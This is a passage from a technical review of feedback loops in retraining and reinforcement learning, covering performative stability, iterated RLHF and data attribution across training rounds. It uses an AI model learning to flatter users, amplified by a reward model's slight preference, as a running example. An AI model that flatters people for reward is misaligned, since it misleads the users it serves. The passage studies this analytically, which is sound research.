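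One example has a single state and two actions, $a$ and $b$. If the policy plays $a$ with probability $\theta$, the reward is $\tfrac12-\varepsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12+\varepsilon\theta$ for $b$. Because $b$ has the higher reward whenever $\theta$ is positive, the only stable policy always plays $b$, for an average reward of $\tfrac12$ per step. Playing $a$ a quarter of the time raises the reward for $b$ and increases the average to $\tfrac12+\varepsilon/8$. An ordinary policy gradient treats the current rewards as fixed, so it drives $\theta$ towards 0. The performative gradient, $\varepsilon(1-4\theta)$, also accounts for how playing $a$ raises the reward for later plays of $b$, and it leads to $\theta=\tfrac14$.

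Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable solution if the environment responds smoothly and the learner adds a strong enough quadratic penalty. The penalty applies to the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. For $S$ states, sensitivities $\varepsilon_r$ for the rewards and $\varepsilon_p$ for the transitions, and an effective horizon $L$ (1 divided by 1 minus the discount factor), their condition on the penalty's strength is

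$$\lambda>12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)\,L^4 .$$

With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, $\varepsilon_r=0.01$ and transitions that never change, $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 76,000. If the reward per step is at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so the reward would have almost no effect on the policy under a penalty this strong. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may well settle with a much weaker penalty, but the theorem offers no practical guarantee at this scale. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) extends the approach to a class of problems with many states.

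Other researchers aim for the optimum instead. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) estimate the missing part of the gradient by deploying slightly altered policies, much as Gao and colleagues estimate the score. They prove that their algorithm finds a performatively optimal policy in polynomial time if a bonus for randomness in the policy outweighs the environment's response and every policy visits every state often enough. In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) derive a version of the policy gradient theorem that includes the environment's response and use it to build an algorithm.

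All these guarantees need some limit on how strongly the environment responds. Farina and Perdomo removed that limit for prediction by allowing mixtures of models. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that mixtures of policies only partly do the same for reinforcement learning. A mixture is *globally* stable if no single policy would have earned more on average in the environments the mixture produced. It is *locally* stable if no small change of policy would have improved the average to first order. Mandal's algorithm reaches local stability in any environment, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, but for some environments no mixture is globally stable.

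His counterexample is a chain of steps with two actions at each. In one version of the environment, the first action is safe at every step, and in the other, the second is. The unsafe action risks ending the episode without reward. The version in effect is always the one in which the current policy survives less often.

In a two-step example where the wrong action is always fatal, a policy that chooses at random survives a quarter of the time. If the mixture consists of nearly random policies that face each version half the time, changing the choice at one step gains as much in one version as it loses in the other, so the mixture is locally stable. But a policy that plays the first action at both steps always survives in one version and never in the other, so it survives half the time on average, twice as often as the mixture.

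The counterexample requires an episode with at least two steps. If the episode is a single action with an immediate reward, local and global stability coincide. A single response to a prompt is such an episode if we treat the whole response as one action. The obstacle therefore arises in longer interactions, where an action also affects later situations.

Mandal also proves an approximate global guarantee when the transition probabilities stay within a distance $\varepsilon_P$ of a fixed reference, however abruptly they change within that range. The remaining instability is at most $\varepsilon_P L^3$ times the discount factor. For $\varepsilon_P=0.01$ and a discount factor of 0.9, this bound is 9, which rules out very little because the total reward is at most 10. The bound is zero if only the rewards respond to the policy. The algorithm keeps a separate weight for every action in every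 state, so the guarantee does not cover a neural network that shares its parameters across states.

### Retrained reward models

The reward can respond to the policy, as in iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers retrain the reward model on the policy's latest outputs. In each iteration, the policy generates pairs of responses, people choose the better response in each pair, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then train the policy against it.

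Wolf and colleagues describe language-model reinforcement learning as performative prediction, with the reward model as the predictor. Let $\phi$ be the reward model's parameters. The distribution map takes $\phi$ to $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$, the distribution of prompts and responses that results from training a policy against that reward model, so the map includes all of policy training. They point out that a policy trained against a stable reward model would not have over-optimised it, because the reward model would still be the best fit to the policy's outputs.

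They then argue that the contraction theorem does not guarantee convergence, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy, so the map is generally not $\varepsilon$-sensitive. They state this without a proof, but the KL-regularised optimum shows when it holds. With two actions, the log-odds of flattery at the optimum are the reference model's log-odds plus $\Delta/\beta$, so

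$$\frac{dp}{d\Delta}=\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\le\frac{1}{4\beta}.$$

Without a penalty, the optimal policy jumps from one action to the other when $\Delta$ changes sign, so no finite sensitivity exists. With a penalty, the policy responds smoothly to the reward gap, and the sensitivity is finite if the gap depends smoothly on $\phi$, though it can still be very large. At the value of $\beta$ that Wolf and colleagues use, the bound is 2,500. If the reference model flatters half the time, raising the reward gap from −0.0005 to 0.0005 raises the optimal flattery rate from 0.7 to 99.3 per cent. Their conclusion is therefore literally true without a penalty. With a weak penalty, the map may satisfy the definition of sensitivity but have $\rho$ far above 1.

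Iterated RLHF may still converge, as retraining sometimes does when $\rho>1$, and a policy with limited training reacts less sharply than the ideal one. Farina and Perdomo's mixture theorem would cover reward models retrained on the preference data from every iteration if their loss were strongly convex, but a neural network's loss is not. Training on all the data so far was also the best way to combine preference data in experiments by Wolf and colleagues.

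A sharp response matters for attribution because it lets a few preference labels have a large effect. If people are almost evenly divided about flattery, a handful of labels may decide the sign of the reward gap, and the policy then amplifies that small difference into a strong tendency. The final stage's rollouts would include thousands of flattering responses with slightly higher rewards, and deleting any one of them would change little. An attribution method that treats the reward as fixed cannot find the labels that decided the sign, because they come from an earlier stage.

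## Models of how a trait spreads over rounds, and which data deserve the credit

We can track the share $p$ of rollouts that show a trait to see when the trait comes from particular rollouts and when it comes from the reward or the starting model. Suppose that in each round we sample rollouts from the current model, select some of them and refit the model completely to the selection. The new model then shows the trait as often as the selected data did. The selection rule determines how $p$ changes over many rounds, and four simple rules give four different answers about what deserves credit for the trait.

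| Trait | Share in the next round | What one round does to a small shift in $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $p$, plus sampling noise | leaves it unchanged on average |
| Rewarded | $\dfrac{(1+s)\,p}{1+sp}$ | multiplies it by $1+s$ while the trait is rare, divides it by $1+s$ once the trait is nearly universal |
| Anchored | $(1-\lambda)\,p+\lambda q$ | multiplies it by $1-\lambda$ |
| Self-reinforcing | $3p^2-2p^3$ | multiplies it by 1.5 near $p=0.5$ and by almost zero near 0 and 1 |

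These models are simplifications, and their numbers are calculated from the rules in the table, not measured on language models, although researchers have published analyses of models closely related to all four. All removals below follow the resampled counterfactual. A frozen replay would be useless here because a complete refit depends only on the latest rollouts, so replaying the old ones would restore the original model one round after the deletion.

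### A neutral trait

A trait is neutral if the selection rule neither favours nor penalises it, like flattery under a filter that checks only whether an answer is correct. With unlimited rollouts, its share would stay constant. With 100 rollouts a round, a model with $p=0.5$ typically produces between 45 and 55 with the trait, and after refitting, whatever share it happened to produce becomes the new $p$. Nothing pulls $p$ back towards 0.5. Eventually a round contains the trait in every rollout or in none, and the share can never change again. For $N$ rollouts a round, this takes about

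$$-2N\,\big[\,p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

rounds on average, which is 139 rounds from $p=0.5$ with $N=100$.

Geneticists call this process Wright–Fisher drift and use it to describe how gene variants spread or vanish by chance. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that a language model that learns only word frequencies follows it exactly when each generation trains only on the previous one's output. A word's expected share stays constant, but random changes accumulate and rare words disappear first. A trait with a 1 per cent share has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a round of 100 rollouts, and once absent it cannot return. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) had already compared the loss of rare words in language models to genetic drift.

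Suppose that 50 of a round's 100 rollouts show the trait and we delete one of those 50. The refitted share is 49/99, or about 0.495. Drift keeps the expected share the same from round to round, so the expected final share falls by about 0.005. Every run ends with either all rollouts showing the trait or none, so the deletion lowers the chance of a takeover from 50 to 49.5 per cent. To detect this, the test from the earlier flattery example would need about 154,000 runs with the rollout and as many without it. No other rollout deserves much more credit. Sampling in the first round accounts for 1 per cent of the variance in the final share, and the first 69 rounds, with 6,900 rollouts, account for half.

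Removing a component of the reward from every round makes no difference, because no component affects the trait. A filter that deletes one rollout with the trait from every round reduces the chance of a takeover from 50 to about 12.5 per cent, because the deletions all act in the same direction and add up, while random changes partly cancel. This shows that the filter could have prevented the trait, but not that the deleted rollouts caused it. In the original run, the odds of a takeover depended on the starting model, and the result was due to chance.

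A developer who sees only that the final model always flatters cannot tell whether drift or selection caused it. Linguists have the same difficulty when one form of a word replaces another. *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (2023) treats the competing forms as a Wright–Fisher population with a selection strength $s$, where $s=0$ means pure drift.

### A rewarded trait

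If the selection rule favours the trait, so that each round multiplies its odds by $1+s$, then at $s=0.05$ a trait that starts at 1 per cent needs $\ln 99/\ln 1.05$, or about 94, rounds to reach 50 per cent. With 10,000 rollouts per round, about 100 in the first round show the trait. Deleting one of those 100 delays the 50 per cent point by a fifth of a round, and deleting half of them delays it by 14 rounds. Removing the reward for the trait from every round keeps $p$ near 1 per cent. The reward therefore deserves the credit for the trait's dominance, while the starting model and the early rollouts affect only when it happens.

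When a trait is rare enough, though, single rollouts can matter. With 100 rollouts a round and a starting share of 1 per cent, the trait usually dies out by chance before selection can spread it. It takes over in about one run in ten, compared with one in a hundred without the reward. If only one rollout in the first round has the trait, deleting that rollout rules out a takeover. When the trait does take over, both the reward and the lucky survival of a few early rollouts were necessary.

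If a developer drops the reward after the trait has reached 50 per cent, the trait becomes neutral, so its share stays at 50 per cent on average rather than returning to 1 per cent. Testing whether a reward caused a trait therefore requires removing the reward from the start of training. Removing it at the end only tests whether the trait still depends on the reward.

Evolutionary theory calls this kind of growth replicator dynamics. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) derives it for a model that trains on outputs people have chosen. In each round, people see $K$ outputs and are more likely to choose one with a higher reward. As $K$ grows, the update approaches multiplying each output's share by its exponentiated reward relative to the average. With $K=2$, the same preference has about half the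 effect, so the preferred outputs take about twice as long to take over.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that the model ends up producing only the outputs with the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as the starting model. A trait can therefore spread because it accompanies something rewarded, as flattery did under the strict filter in the previous section. The spread is then due to both the reward for correctness and the correlation between flattery and correctness in the starting model, even though flattery itself was not rewarded.

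They also prove that this limit is unstable, meaning that a small change in the reward can produce a completely different final model. In the two-outcome case, $s=0.001$ leads to a model that always shows the trait and $s=-0.001$ to one that never does. But at $s=0.001$, the trait takes about 4,600 rounds to go from 50 to 99 per cent, so the instability hardly matters in a short run.

Policy gradients can follow similar dynamics. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Rad and colleagues that describes group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as a replicator flow. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. A plain policy gradient spreads a rare trait much more slowly. In the two-action policy of the previous section, a step raises the log-odds by $\eta\Delta\,p(1-p)$ instead of a constant,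 because a policy that rarely shows a trait rarely receives the reward for it. With $\eta\Delta=0.05$, the trait takes about 2,160 steps to go from 1 to 50 per cent.

### An anchored trait

Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the data in every round is fixed reference data, such as the human-written answers in the previous section, and the trait has frequency $q$ in those reference data. Without other pressures, $p$ again approaches $q$. At $\lambda=0.1$, about 35 per cent of a one-off change remains after ten rounds, because $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$.

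Suppose a component of the reward adds one percentage point to $p$ in every round. With feedback of 0.9, its effect accumulates to 6.5 points after ten rounds and 10 points in the limit, which matches the tenfold multiplier from the general influence formula. If we delete the extra flattering rollouts from one round only, $p$ falls by one point, and 0.35 of a point of that drop remains ten rounds later.

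The reference data determine the level $q$. Deleting them is a poor test of this, because the trait then becomes neutral and its expected rate stays at the starting model's level. If 20 per cent of answers are flattering in both the starting model's output and the reference data, deleting the reference data from every round leaves the expected rate at 20 per cent, while replacing them with answers that never flatter brings the rate to zero. An experiment that removes data from every round should therefore specify what replaces them.

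Hardt proves that the starting model's influence vanishes even if the share of fresh data shrinks from round to round, provided that the shares add up to infinity. This happens with shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the influence remains forever. Keeping all old data also slows forgetting, because each addition makes up a smaller part of the growing pool. Suppose the pool starts with one unit of data and each round adds another unit, a tenth of it fresh. After ten rounds, 81 per cent of the starting model's distance from the fresh data remains. By Hardt's formula, getting down to 35 per cent would take about 56,000 rounds.

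The convergence theorem in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023), described in the previous section, also assumes that the starting model is good enough, meaning close to the target. The theorem therefore cannot show that retraining would remove the influence of a starting model far from the target, which limits what we can conclude about which data deserve the credit.

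Reference data can also hold back a rewarded trait. If the trait appears in 1 per cent of the reference data and $\lambda=0.1$, its share settles at only 1.8 per cent when $s=0.05$, but at 70 per cent when $s=0.5$. Above about $s=0.11$, selection spreads the trait faster than the reference data dilute it. Below that value, removing the reward makes little difference, but removing the reference data lets the trait take over. A single experiment could therefore miss how the reward and the reference data interact.

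### A self-reinforcing trait

The selection rule can also favour whatever the model already does most often. Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question, and the trait is giving the first one. In each round it answers many times in groups of three, and the developer keeps the majority answer of each group. The first answer wins a group if it appears three times or exactly twice, so

$$p_{t+1}=p_t^3+3p_t^2(1-p_t)=3p_t^2-2p_t^3 .$$

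If the share of rollouts giving the first answer starts at 0.52, it rises to 0.53, 0.54, 0.57, 0.60 and 0.65 over the next five rounds and exceeds 0.99 after ten. If it starts at 0.48, it falls below 0.01 in the same time. When 52 of the first 100 rollouts give the first answer, deleting five of those 52 lowers the refitted share to 47/95, just below half, and the model converges on the opposite answer. Deleting five rollouts from a later round in which 90 of 100 give the first answer does not change the outcome.

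Removing the majority rule in every round leads to a different conclusion. If the developer keeps a random answer from each group instead, the expected share stays at 0.52. The majority rule is therefore responsible for the rise to 100 per cent. But it treats both answers alike, so it cannot explain why this answer prevailed over the other.

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which improves a language model on questions without known answers, uses this kind of reward. The model answers each question several times, and responses that match the most common answer earn a reward. Several papers prove that this locks in the model's initial preference. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1 even if that answer is wrong. *Co-RL* (2026) derives an equation for two answers in which $p=\tfrac12$ is an unstable equilibrium, as in the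 model above. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves that training on expected rewards converges to the starting model's most probable answer, but it explicitly leaves out sampling noise. Without that noise, the starting model alone determines which answer wins.

With 100 selected answers a round, noise often reverses a small lead. Near 0.5, each round multiplies the distance from 0.5 by 1.5 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. In a linear approximation, a run that starts at 0.52 has only a 67 per cent chance of ending at 1. Deleting one rollout from the first round lowers that chance to 63 per cent, a drop about eight times as large as in the neutral model. Sampling in the next round accounts for 56 per cent of the noise that decides the outcome, and sampling over the next three rounds accounts for 91 per cent. In a contracting loop, by contrast, nearly all the effect of sampling on the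 final model comes from the last few rounds.

Hwang and colleagues derive the corresponding probability for TTRL. When two answers are nearly tied, the chance that the trailing one wins is the probability that a normally distributed noise term exceeds the initial gap. The noise grows with the square root of the step size, so smaller steps make the answer that the starting model prefers more likely to win. The researchers tested this prediction on three language models with up to 7 billion parameters, using 500 multiple-choice questions per model. Before training, they simulated each run from the model's initial gradients. These simulations predicted the winning answers better than a logistic regression fitted to the actual outcomes. In the runs that they continued for 300 steps, an answer reached 95 per cent in 1,792 cases, and no other answer overtook it in any of them.

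*SIMIT* (2026) bounds the probability that the initially leading answer stays ahead for a given number of rounds. Early rollouts deserve substantial credit when two answers start close together but very little when one starts far ahead.

The order of training conditions can also matter. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports an experiment that slowly changed the strength of an exploration term during majority-vote training on 64 questions. As the term weakened, the model collapsed onto single answers. When the term was strengthened again, the model left the collapsed state only at a value higher than the one at which it had collapsed, by 0.21 in one run and 0.16 in another. Between these two values, the model can stay in either state under the same reward and prompts, and which one it is in depends only on its training history.

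### Runs that stop early

Most of these rules concern where a run eventually ends, but developers usually stop much sooner. After 20 rounds, the frequency of a neutral trait that started at 50 per cent has a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points across runs, and few runs have reached 0 or 100 per cent. A rewarded trait with $s=0.05$ rises from 1 per cent to only 4.2 per cent after 30 rounds. Deleting half of the first round's rollouts with the trait doesn't change the eventual limit, but it lowers the trait's frequency in a model released after 30 rounds to 2.1 per cent.

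The effect also depends on when we measure it. Deleting half of these rollouts lowers the share by half a percentage point at first, by 17 points around round 94, when the trait is taking over, and by 0.6 points at round 200. Lee, Smith and colleagues (*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, 2025) found similar peaks in ordinary training on fixed data. They trained a small network to learn the features of animals and plants. The dog example helped the network learn about sparrows while it was separating animals from plants, but hindered it later, when it was separating mammals from birds. Leaving out an example only during the period of its greatest influence changed the result more than leaving it out at other times. An influence estimate should therefore come with the checkpoint at which it applies.

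### Traits that share parameters

The four models give each trait its own $p$, but in a neural network every update changes many behaviours. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how strongly prompts affect one another when a language model trains on mathematics problems. With batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's response to it. An update based on majority votes still raised the expected reward for correct answers on 82 per cent of 76 prompts whose majority answer was wrong, because the other prompts in the batch outweighed the wrong label.

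This seems to contradict the lock-in that Hwang and colleagues observed. One difference is that Hwang and colleagues trained on the same questions at every step, and Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail when training repeats the same prompts until errors accumulate. Shared parameters can also weaken lock-in. When Hwang and colleagues trained on 64 questions together, the initially leading answer won 68 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent without sharing. Even with a single question, updates to unpopular answers can make the leading answer less likely if its parameters overlap more with theirs. A formula that ignores this overlap fitted the results only when the researchers multiplied the step size by 12 to 40.

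Reward errors matter most for traits when they push the model in the same direction across prompts. Wilson and colleagues flipped up to 30 per cent of the correct labels at random, and the direction of the expected update stayed the same. When they flipped the same share by a common rule, favouring short wrong answers over long correct ones, the direction changed greatly. A reward that slightly favours flattery on every prompt resembles the rule-based flips. Each rollout contributes little, but the effect adds up across the batch, so the credit belongs to the reward's general preference rather than to any single episode.

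The mix of prompts can determine the direction of that preference. Suppose that flattery has a 5 per cent advantage on requests for advice and a 5 per cent disadvantage on mathematics problems, and that the model cannot learn to flatter on only one kind of prompt. If 60 per cent of the prompts are requests for advice, the odds of flattery grow by about 1 per cent a round. If 40 per cent are, the odds shrink by about 1 per cent a round. The reward function is the same in both cases, so the choice of prompts explains the difference. The appropriate test is to change the mix in every round.

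### Rollouts with close substitutes

Close substitutes can hide a rollout's importance, as in the earlier case of the texts about quantum computing. In the majority example, where 52 of 100 rollouts have the trait, deleting any single rollout leaves the winner unchanged if later rounds add no noise. Each rollout on its own therefore gets no credit, although deleting any five with the trait reverses the outcome.

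Adding up the influences of individual rollouts can understate their combined effect. In the rewarded example with 10,000 rollouts a round, deleting one of the 100 that show the trait delays the takeover by a fifth of a round. A hundred such delays would add up to about 20 rounds, but deleting all 100 rollouts prevents the takeover. A better test is to delete all the rollouts that show the trait from one round and compare the result with deleting the same number at random.

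Even this deletion may not eliminate the trait from a neural network, which can keep some tendency towards it from earlier training or learn it from related responses. If the deletion leaves the trait in one rollout in 10,000, a reward with $s=0.05$ still brings it to 50 per cent of rollouts, about 95 rounds later than before.

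## Experiments that measure the strength of the feedback

The influence formulas depend on how much of a change in the deployed model carries over to the next one. Perdomo and colleagues ran an experiment on this in the 2020 paper that introduced performative prediction, using real credit records to simulate a bank. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts which applicants will default. Applicants then adjusted the features under their control, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. Because the simulation penalized larger adjustments more, each of these features moved by $\varepsilon$ times its weight in the model. The adjustments did not affect who defaulted.

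Retraining settled after a few refits when $\varepsilon$ was small and diverged when it was large. Taking a single gradient step per round produced the same pattern more slowly. The researchers chose $\varepsilon$ themselves, so the simulation illustrates the contraction theorem but does not estimate how strongly real applicants respond.

### Lending, education and routing

Gao and colleagues measured $\nabla G$, the derivative of the retraining map, in three kinds of system. They ran each system 10,000 times and counted how often a nominal 95 per cent confidence interval contained the model that unlimited data would have produced. They calculated the intervals both with and without accounting for the error carried over from earlier rounds.

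Their lending market has one parameter, $\theta$, which sets how steeply the predicted chance of default rises with a borrower's risk score. Higher predictions lead to higher interest rates, which drive away safer borrowers, so the share of high-risk borrowers rises with $\theta$ along an S-shaped curve. With weak feedback, the curve is nearly flat, and raising $\theta$ from 0.03 to 0.07 increases the high-risk share from 40.6 to 41.4 per cent. With strong feedback, the same change increases the share from 13 to 67 per cent.

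The education system starts from data on a programme that encourages students to see ability as something they can develop. A model with four parameters predicts whether a student will reach a set level of achievement, and students with a low predicted chance are more likely to enter the programme. A neural network, fitted to the original data and then held fixed, generates the students' results. The programme can change a student's achievement, so the model affects the outcomes it is later trained on.

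The third system uses a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that can answer questions in a fast or a slow mode. The questions come from GSM8K, which contains mathematical word problems, and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. The model attempts each question five times, and a small router picks the mode for each attempt at random, with probabilities that depend on five features of the question. Each answer receives a score for correctness minus a small penalty for length. The mode that produced the best answer becomes the label for that question, and the router learns to predict these labels. A router that picks the slow mode more often therefore gives it more chances to produce the best answer.

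The table gives the norm of $\nabla G$ near the end of each run. This norm is the largest factor by which one refit can multiply a small change in the deployed model. The third column applies the earlier formula for persistent influence, whose multiplier is at most $1/(1-\lVert\nabla G\rVert)$ when the norm is below 1. The last two columns give the coverage of the current model.

| System | Norm of $\nabla G$ | Largest multiplier for a persistent change | Coverage with inherited error | Coverage without it |
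|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, weak feedback | 0.008 | 1.01 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Lending, strong feedback | 0.57 | 2.34 | 94.7% | 88.8% |
| Education | 0.13 | 1.15 | 95.1% | 94.8% |
| Language-model routing | 0.066 | 1.07 | 94.7% | 94.7% |

The covariance recursion approximately predicts the loss of coverage under strong feedback. With a constant derivative of 0.57, the variance settles at 1.49 times that of a single refit. An interval based on the last refit alone should then cover the true value 89.2 per cent of the time, close to the observed 88.8. In the routing system, inherited error adds less than half a per cent to the largest variance, so ignoring it makes almost no difference.

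The routing result implies that the classical influence function would be nearly right for attribution in that setting. Near the stable point, adding a small source of data to every round would shift the router at most 7 per cent further than the classical formula predicts. If the source were added only once, less than half a per cent of the shift would remain after two more rounds. In the lending market with strong feedback, the classical formula would leave out more than half of the effect of a source added every round.

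Even weak feedback can matter to an estimate of where retraining ends. An interval from the first refit contained the stable point in only 85 per cent of the routing runs, compared with 80 per cent in the education system and 82 and 4 per cent in the two lending markets. The first refit uses data from an arbitrary starting model. With 10,000 questions per round, the routing system's intervals are so narrow that even a small difference between the first refit and the stable point can leave the stable point outside them.

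The worst-case theory implies much slower convergence than these measurements do. Gao and colleagues reported the routing results after 55 rounds because their guaranteed bound on the remaining distance to the stable point did not fall below 0.001 until then. If each round multiplied the distance by 0.066, three rounds would reduce it more than 3,000-fold.

### How far the measured values generalise

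The norm of $\nabla G$ depends on how the developer fits the model as well as how the data respond. In the weak lending market, a penalty on large parameters supplies about nine tenths of the curvature $H$ that resists a change in $\theta$. Recalculating the derivative from the published set-up gives 0.0079 with the penalty, which matches the reported value, and about 0.03 without it.

The fitting procedure may matter even more for the router. Suppose that the two modes were equally good and that the router learned from every winner with equal weight and no penalty. The slow mode would then win as often as the router chose it. Because the router makes 20 per cent of its choices at random, the refitted router would copy 80 per cent of any change in its predecessor, and the norm of $\nabla G$ would be 0.8. The actual router, which was fitted with a penalty on its parameters and more weight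 on questions where one mode has a clear advantage, barely changed. On GSM8K, the slow mode had an average score of 0.71 and the fast mode 0.11, yet at the stable point the router sent only 56 per cent of attempts to the slow mode. The router's average score on GSM8K rose from 0.41 to 0.45.

The language model was frozen, so training could change how often each mode answered but not what either mode wrote. The figure of 0.066 therefore measures the feedback in a five-feature router. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, training changes the parameters that generate the rollouts. In the earlier example of rejection sampling, the strict filter fully preserves any change in the proportions of equally acceptable responses, which corresponds to a factor of 1.

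Estimating weak feedback is also difficult. In the weak lending market, the estimated derivative had a typical error of 0.0061 against a true value of 0.0079, so the estimate was only slightly better than assuming no feedback. In the routing system, where the researchers knew the router's probabilities and could calculate the distributional score exactly, the error was 0.0105 for a norm of 0.066.

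The operators of a deployed model may not know whether it is causing the changes in its data. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that temporarily replaces the model's predictions with an artificial pattern. The test divides the range of a feature into bands, predicts 0 and 1 in alternate bands, and swaps the predictions after a fixed number of cases. If the number of cases in each band rises and falls with these swaps, the predictions are probably responsible, because an outside trend is unlikely to match their timing.

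In simulated streams of 100,000 cases, the test detected feedback more often when each pattern lasted longer, and it often missed weak feedback when the periods were short. Its false-detection rate ranged from 0 to 20 per cent, despite a nominal threshold of 1 per cent. Useful predictions are also lost while the test runs, and it shows whether feedback exists but does not estimate $\nabla G$.

### The sampling effect in reinforcement learning

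Liu and colleagues compared their full RL-IF estimator with RL-IF-opt, which leaves out the sampling effect. Because noise usually hides the effect of deleting a single sample, they used the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which tests predictions about groups of samples.

To calculate the linear datamodeling score (LDS), researchers draw many random subsets of the training data and add up the estimated influences of the samples in each to get a predicted change. They then delete each subset in turn, retrain the model, and measure the actual change. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes, so it equals 1 if the estimator puts the subsets in the right order. Adding up influences ignores interactions between samples, such as those between close substitutes.

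Liu and colleagues trained two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah, to move, using two consecutive rounds of PPO. They drew 100 subsets of 4,096 samples and retrained 32 times without each subset, with the changed policy generating new rollouts. They repeated this with three random seeds, for a total of 9,600 reruns per robot. They also tested single deletions in FrozenLake, a grid-navigation task small enough to rerun many times.

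The table includes TracIn, a simpler method that compares a sample's gradient with the gradient of the measured property and does not follow later updates. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Estimator | Ant, LDS | HalfCheetah, LDS | FrozenLake, correlation for single deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 | 0.538 ± 0.165 |
| RL-IF-opt | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 | 0.461 ± 0.161 |
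| RL-IF, full | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 | 0.687 ± 0.041 |

On both robots, including the sampling effect made practically no difference. But the correlation was only about 0.2 with either estimator, so both predict only a small part of the differences between subsets, partly because the measured changes contain noise. Each subset also contained as many samples as a full round of rollouts in the researchers' standard configuration for these robots, and a first-order approximation may be inaccurate for deletions that large.

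Using only two rounds also limits the sampling effect. Deleting a sample from the first round can affect only one later batch of rollouts, and deleting one from the second round has no sampling effect. As an earlier section showed, PPO's importance weights can also shift much of the feedback into the optimization effect, which both versions include.

The FrozenLake result suggests the opposite. Including the sampling effect raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.69, but the first figure has a standard error of 0.16. TracIn, which ignores both effects on later rounds, also scored higher than RL-IF-opt. The sampling effect may well be larger in this task, but the comparison is too noisy to show how much it matters.

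Liu and colleagues suggest that the tasks might differ because of the curvature of the loss and the learning rate. Curvature tends to pull a displaced model back towards its original path, while a higher learning rate lets the new rollouts move it further. The largest curvature was about 2,400 for Ant and 65 for HalfCheetah but only 1.3 for FrozenLake, whose learning rate was also 50 times higher. The researchers write that the sampling effect "need not" be small everywhere and leave open when it becomes dominant.

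Their tests over longer periods do not resolve this question. They compared RL-IF with actual retraining over one to five rounds and found that the correlation fell only slowly, but the retraining reused the old rollouts, so both the measured result and the prediction leave out the sampling effect. They also tried windows of up to ten rounds in RINSE, their data filter. The benefit levelled off at about five rounds, and the longest windows sometimes gave slightly worse results. Because RINSE uses RL-IF-opt and replays old rollouts, the missing sampling effect, the growing mismatch between old rollouts and the changed policy, or both could explain this pattern.

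### Whether the omitted effect compounds

Hu and colleagues warned in 2025 that ignoring the feedback could produce exponentially growing errors, but they gave no derivation or measurement. They also considered the effect hard to calculate, because drawing a sample is a random step that can't be differentiated. The distributional score avoids this problem by differentiating the probabilities of the samples instead of the samples themselves, which is why RL-IF uses it.

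The running example shows how the warning and the results on the two robots can both be right. With feedback of $\varepsilon=0.25$ and 32 gradient steps of size 0.01 per round, each round after a one-off deletion multiplies the resulting shift in the model by about 0.79. An estimate that leaves out the sampling effect uses a factor of 0.72 instead. After two rounds, 63 per cent of the shift remains, compared with the estimate of 53 per cent. After 50 rounds, the estimate is too small by a factor of 93, but only 0.001 per cent of the original shift remains.

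The relative error therefore grows exponentially while the absolute error disappears. A developer could ignore the absolute error for a one-off deletion in a loop that contracts. If a source of data is present in every round, however, the error remains, and in this example it would eventually reach a quarter of the source's influence.

If the loop amplifies changes, the absolute error of an estimate that omits the sampling effect can grow too. Suppose selection multiplies a small shift in a rare trait by 1.05 each round, entirely through the sampling effect. If the trait were still rare after 100 rounds, the shift would be 131 times its original size, but the estimate would still put it at its original size.

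Liu and colleagues support their use of RL-IF-opt with a theorem about the gap between the two versions. They assume that the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the deletion,

$$\eta_t=\frac{\eta_0}{M(t-k)},$$

where $k$ is the round of the deletion and $M$ is the number of gradient steps per round. After $N$ further rounds, the gap is then at most

$$e^{\alpha}N^{\alpha}-1$$

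times the product of the norms of the optimization effect in each round. The constant $\alpha$ grows with the initial step size $\eta_0$, the size of the gradients, and the sensitivity of the rollout probabilities to the model's parameters.

This bound is useful only when $\alpha$ is small.

| Rounds after the deletion | $\alpha=0.01$ | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
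| 10 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 26 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 271 |

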